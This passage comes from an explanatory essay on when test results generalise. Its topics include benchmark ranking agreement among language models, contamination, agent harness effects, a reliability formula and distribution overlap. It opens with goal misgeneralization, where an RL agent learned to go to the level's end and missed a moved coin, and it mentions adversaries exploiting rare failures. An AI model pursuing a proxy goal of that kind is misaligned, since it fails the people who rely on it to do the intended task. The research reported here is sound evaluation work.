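The remedy was to train on levels that separate the two rules. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in testing. Training still included no coins in the other 80%, so the frequency bound could not have predicted this success. The agent succeeded because only going to the coin still earned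 the reward every time.

### Do rankings of language models carry over?

Whether one language model's lead over another carries over depends on how the two distributions differ. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of about one pair of models in four. Even benchmarks of the same type, such as the two in mathematics, often disagreed.

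Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had trained on more material resembling a particular benchmark, so they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about one pair of models in eight in opposite orders. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for two sets of mathematics problems, using a method that needs no training examples.

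This supports the idea that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models usually beat small ones across that range, so rankings of leading models with similar abilities may agree less. The rankings after extra training also help only people who plan to train a model further, because anyone who will use a model as released needs its ranking in that form.

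*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares rankings of language models on original, reworded and newly generated questions. It reports that earlier exposure to test questions mostly raises scores without changing the order. Exposure can change the order only if it helps some models more than others.

In extreme cases, a lead on one set of questions disappears on another. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, ahead of the much stronger GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. A 7-point difference on 100 questions could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why the 15.5-point lead disappeared.

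Rewording questions can change test results even without memorisation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions when the wording changed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, reports tests of seven small models. On one task, two smaller models beat larger ones from the same families with the original wording but lost to them on reworded versions.

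### The same models with different software

A language model that works as an agent, for example by writing and running programs, needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives it tools, returns error messages and determines when it stops. Changing the harness can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a set of programming tasks on which a change of harness reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, leaving Claude's lead at 22 points.

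With newer models, the order can change as well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

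Claude leads by about 8 percentage points in OpenHands, and GPT leads by 30 in PI. If we treat the two models' results as independent, each difference has a standard error of roughly 9 points. Claude's lead could therefore be luck, but the harness clearly affects the gap between the models.

Li and colleagues found some of the reasons in the run records. PI puts no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block a run. GPT set its own limits on most commands and did well with this simple harness. Another model, Kimi K3, often requested tools in the wrong format, and OpenHands stopped 48 of Kimi's runs after the model repeated the same faulty request. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points, while the best harness for each of the other four models varied by benchmark.

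*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found smaller effects. On a set of difficult programming tasks, none of the three harnesses was better than another on average across seven models, although each was best for at least one model. On a larger set, two harnesses with the same model scored within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a harness that helps one model and hurts another can have no effect on average and still change the models' order.

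Model rankings on rule compliance can change too. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking rules, one Qwen model had the highest compliance of four models (93.6%) when the harness included a reviewer, but the lowest (82.1%) when it had to search for the rules itself. With 156 cases per combination of model and harness, the exact order of the models is uncertain.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far one can trust such rankings. Reliability here is the share of the variation in measured results that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For models, it is

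M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s)),

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T the variance due to models doing better on different tasks, S the variance due to their doing better in different harnesses, and E the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and s harnesses. More tasks shrink only the terms divided by t. If S is as large as M and the test uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks it contains. With six harnesses the ceiling is 0.86.

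On nine agent benchmarks, each with two or three harnesses, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability for the models alone by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

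As of late 2026, an agent leaderboard is good evidence of how the same combinations of model and harness would rank on more tasks of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of which model would do best in a different harness or on different work.

### Overlap, causes and opponents

Overlap between the test and later use is the easiest condition to check. A user can sort recent instances into kinds, compare their shares with those in the test, and estimate B. The choice of kinds matters because the frequency bound assumes that the strategy fails equally often on a given kind in the test and in use. If a new hospital sorts its tissue images only by tumour type, they may seem to overlap almost completely with the test images. Sorting them by stain as well might show that the test contained nothing like them.

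When two distributions don't overlap, a lead can carry over only if its cause is present in both. Kimi had difficulty with tool requests on more than one benchmark, which helps explain why the same harness suited it on all three. Evolved packing heuristics often owed their advantage to particular item sizes and lost it when the sizes changed. A good way to test a suspected cause is to change one thing that had always accompanied it, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. In forecasting competitions, new series can similarly show whether a method has learned patterns that many series share.

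An opponent can undo a lead even if the cause of the lead persists and the test contained every kind of instance. If a strategy fails on one kind of instance that makes up 0.01% of the test, it will always fail against an opponent who can produce that kind every time. Players who know the ring attack on KataGo similarly steer games towards a ring.

People can have this effect without trying to make the strategy fail. If the packing firm charges the same price for every order, customers with orders of kind C, which cost H1 40 to pack, have a reason to prefer the firm to competitors that charge by cost. The share of C orders could then rise far above any share in the firm's records.
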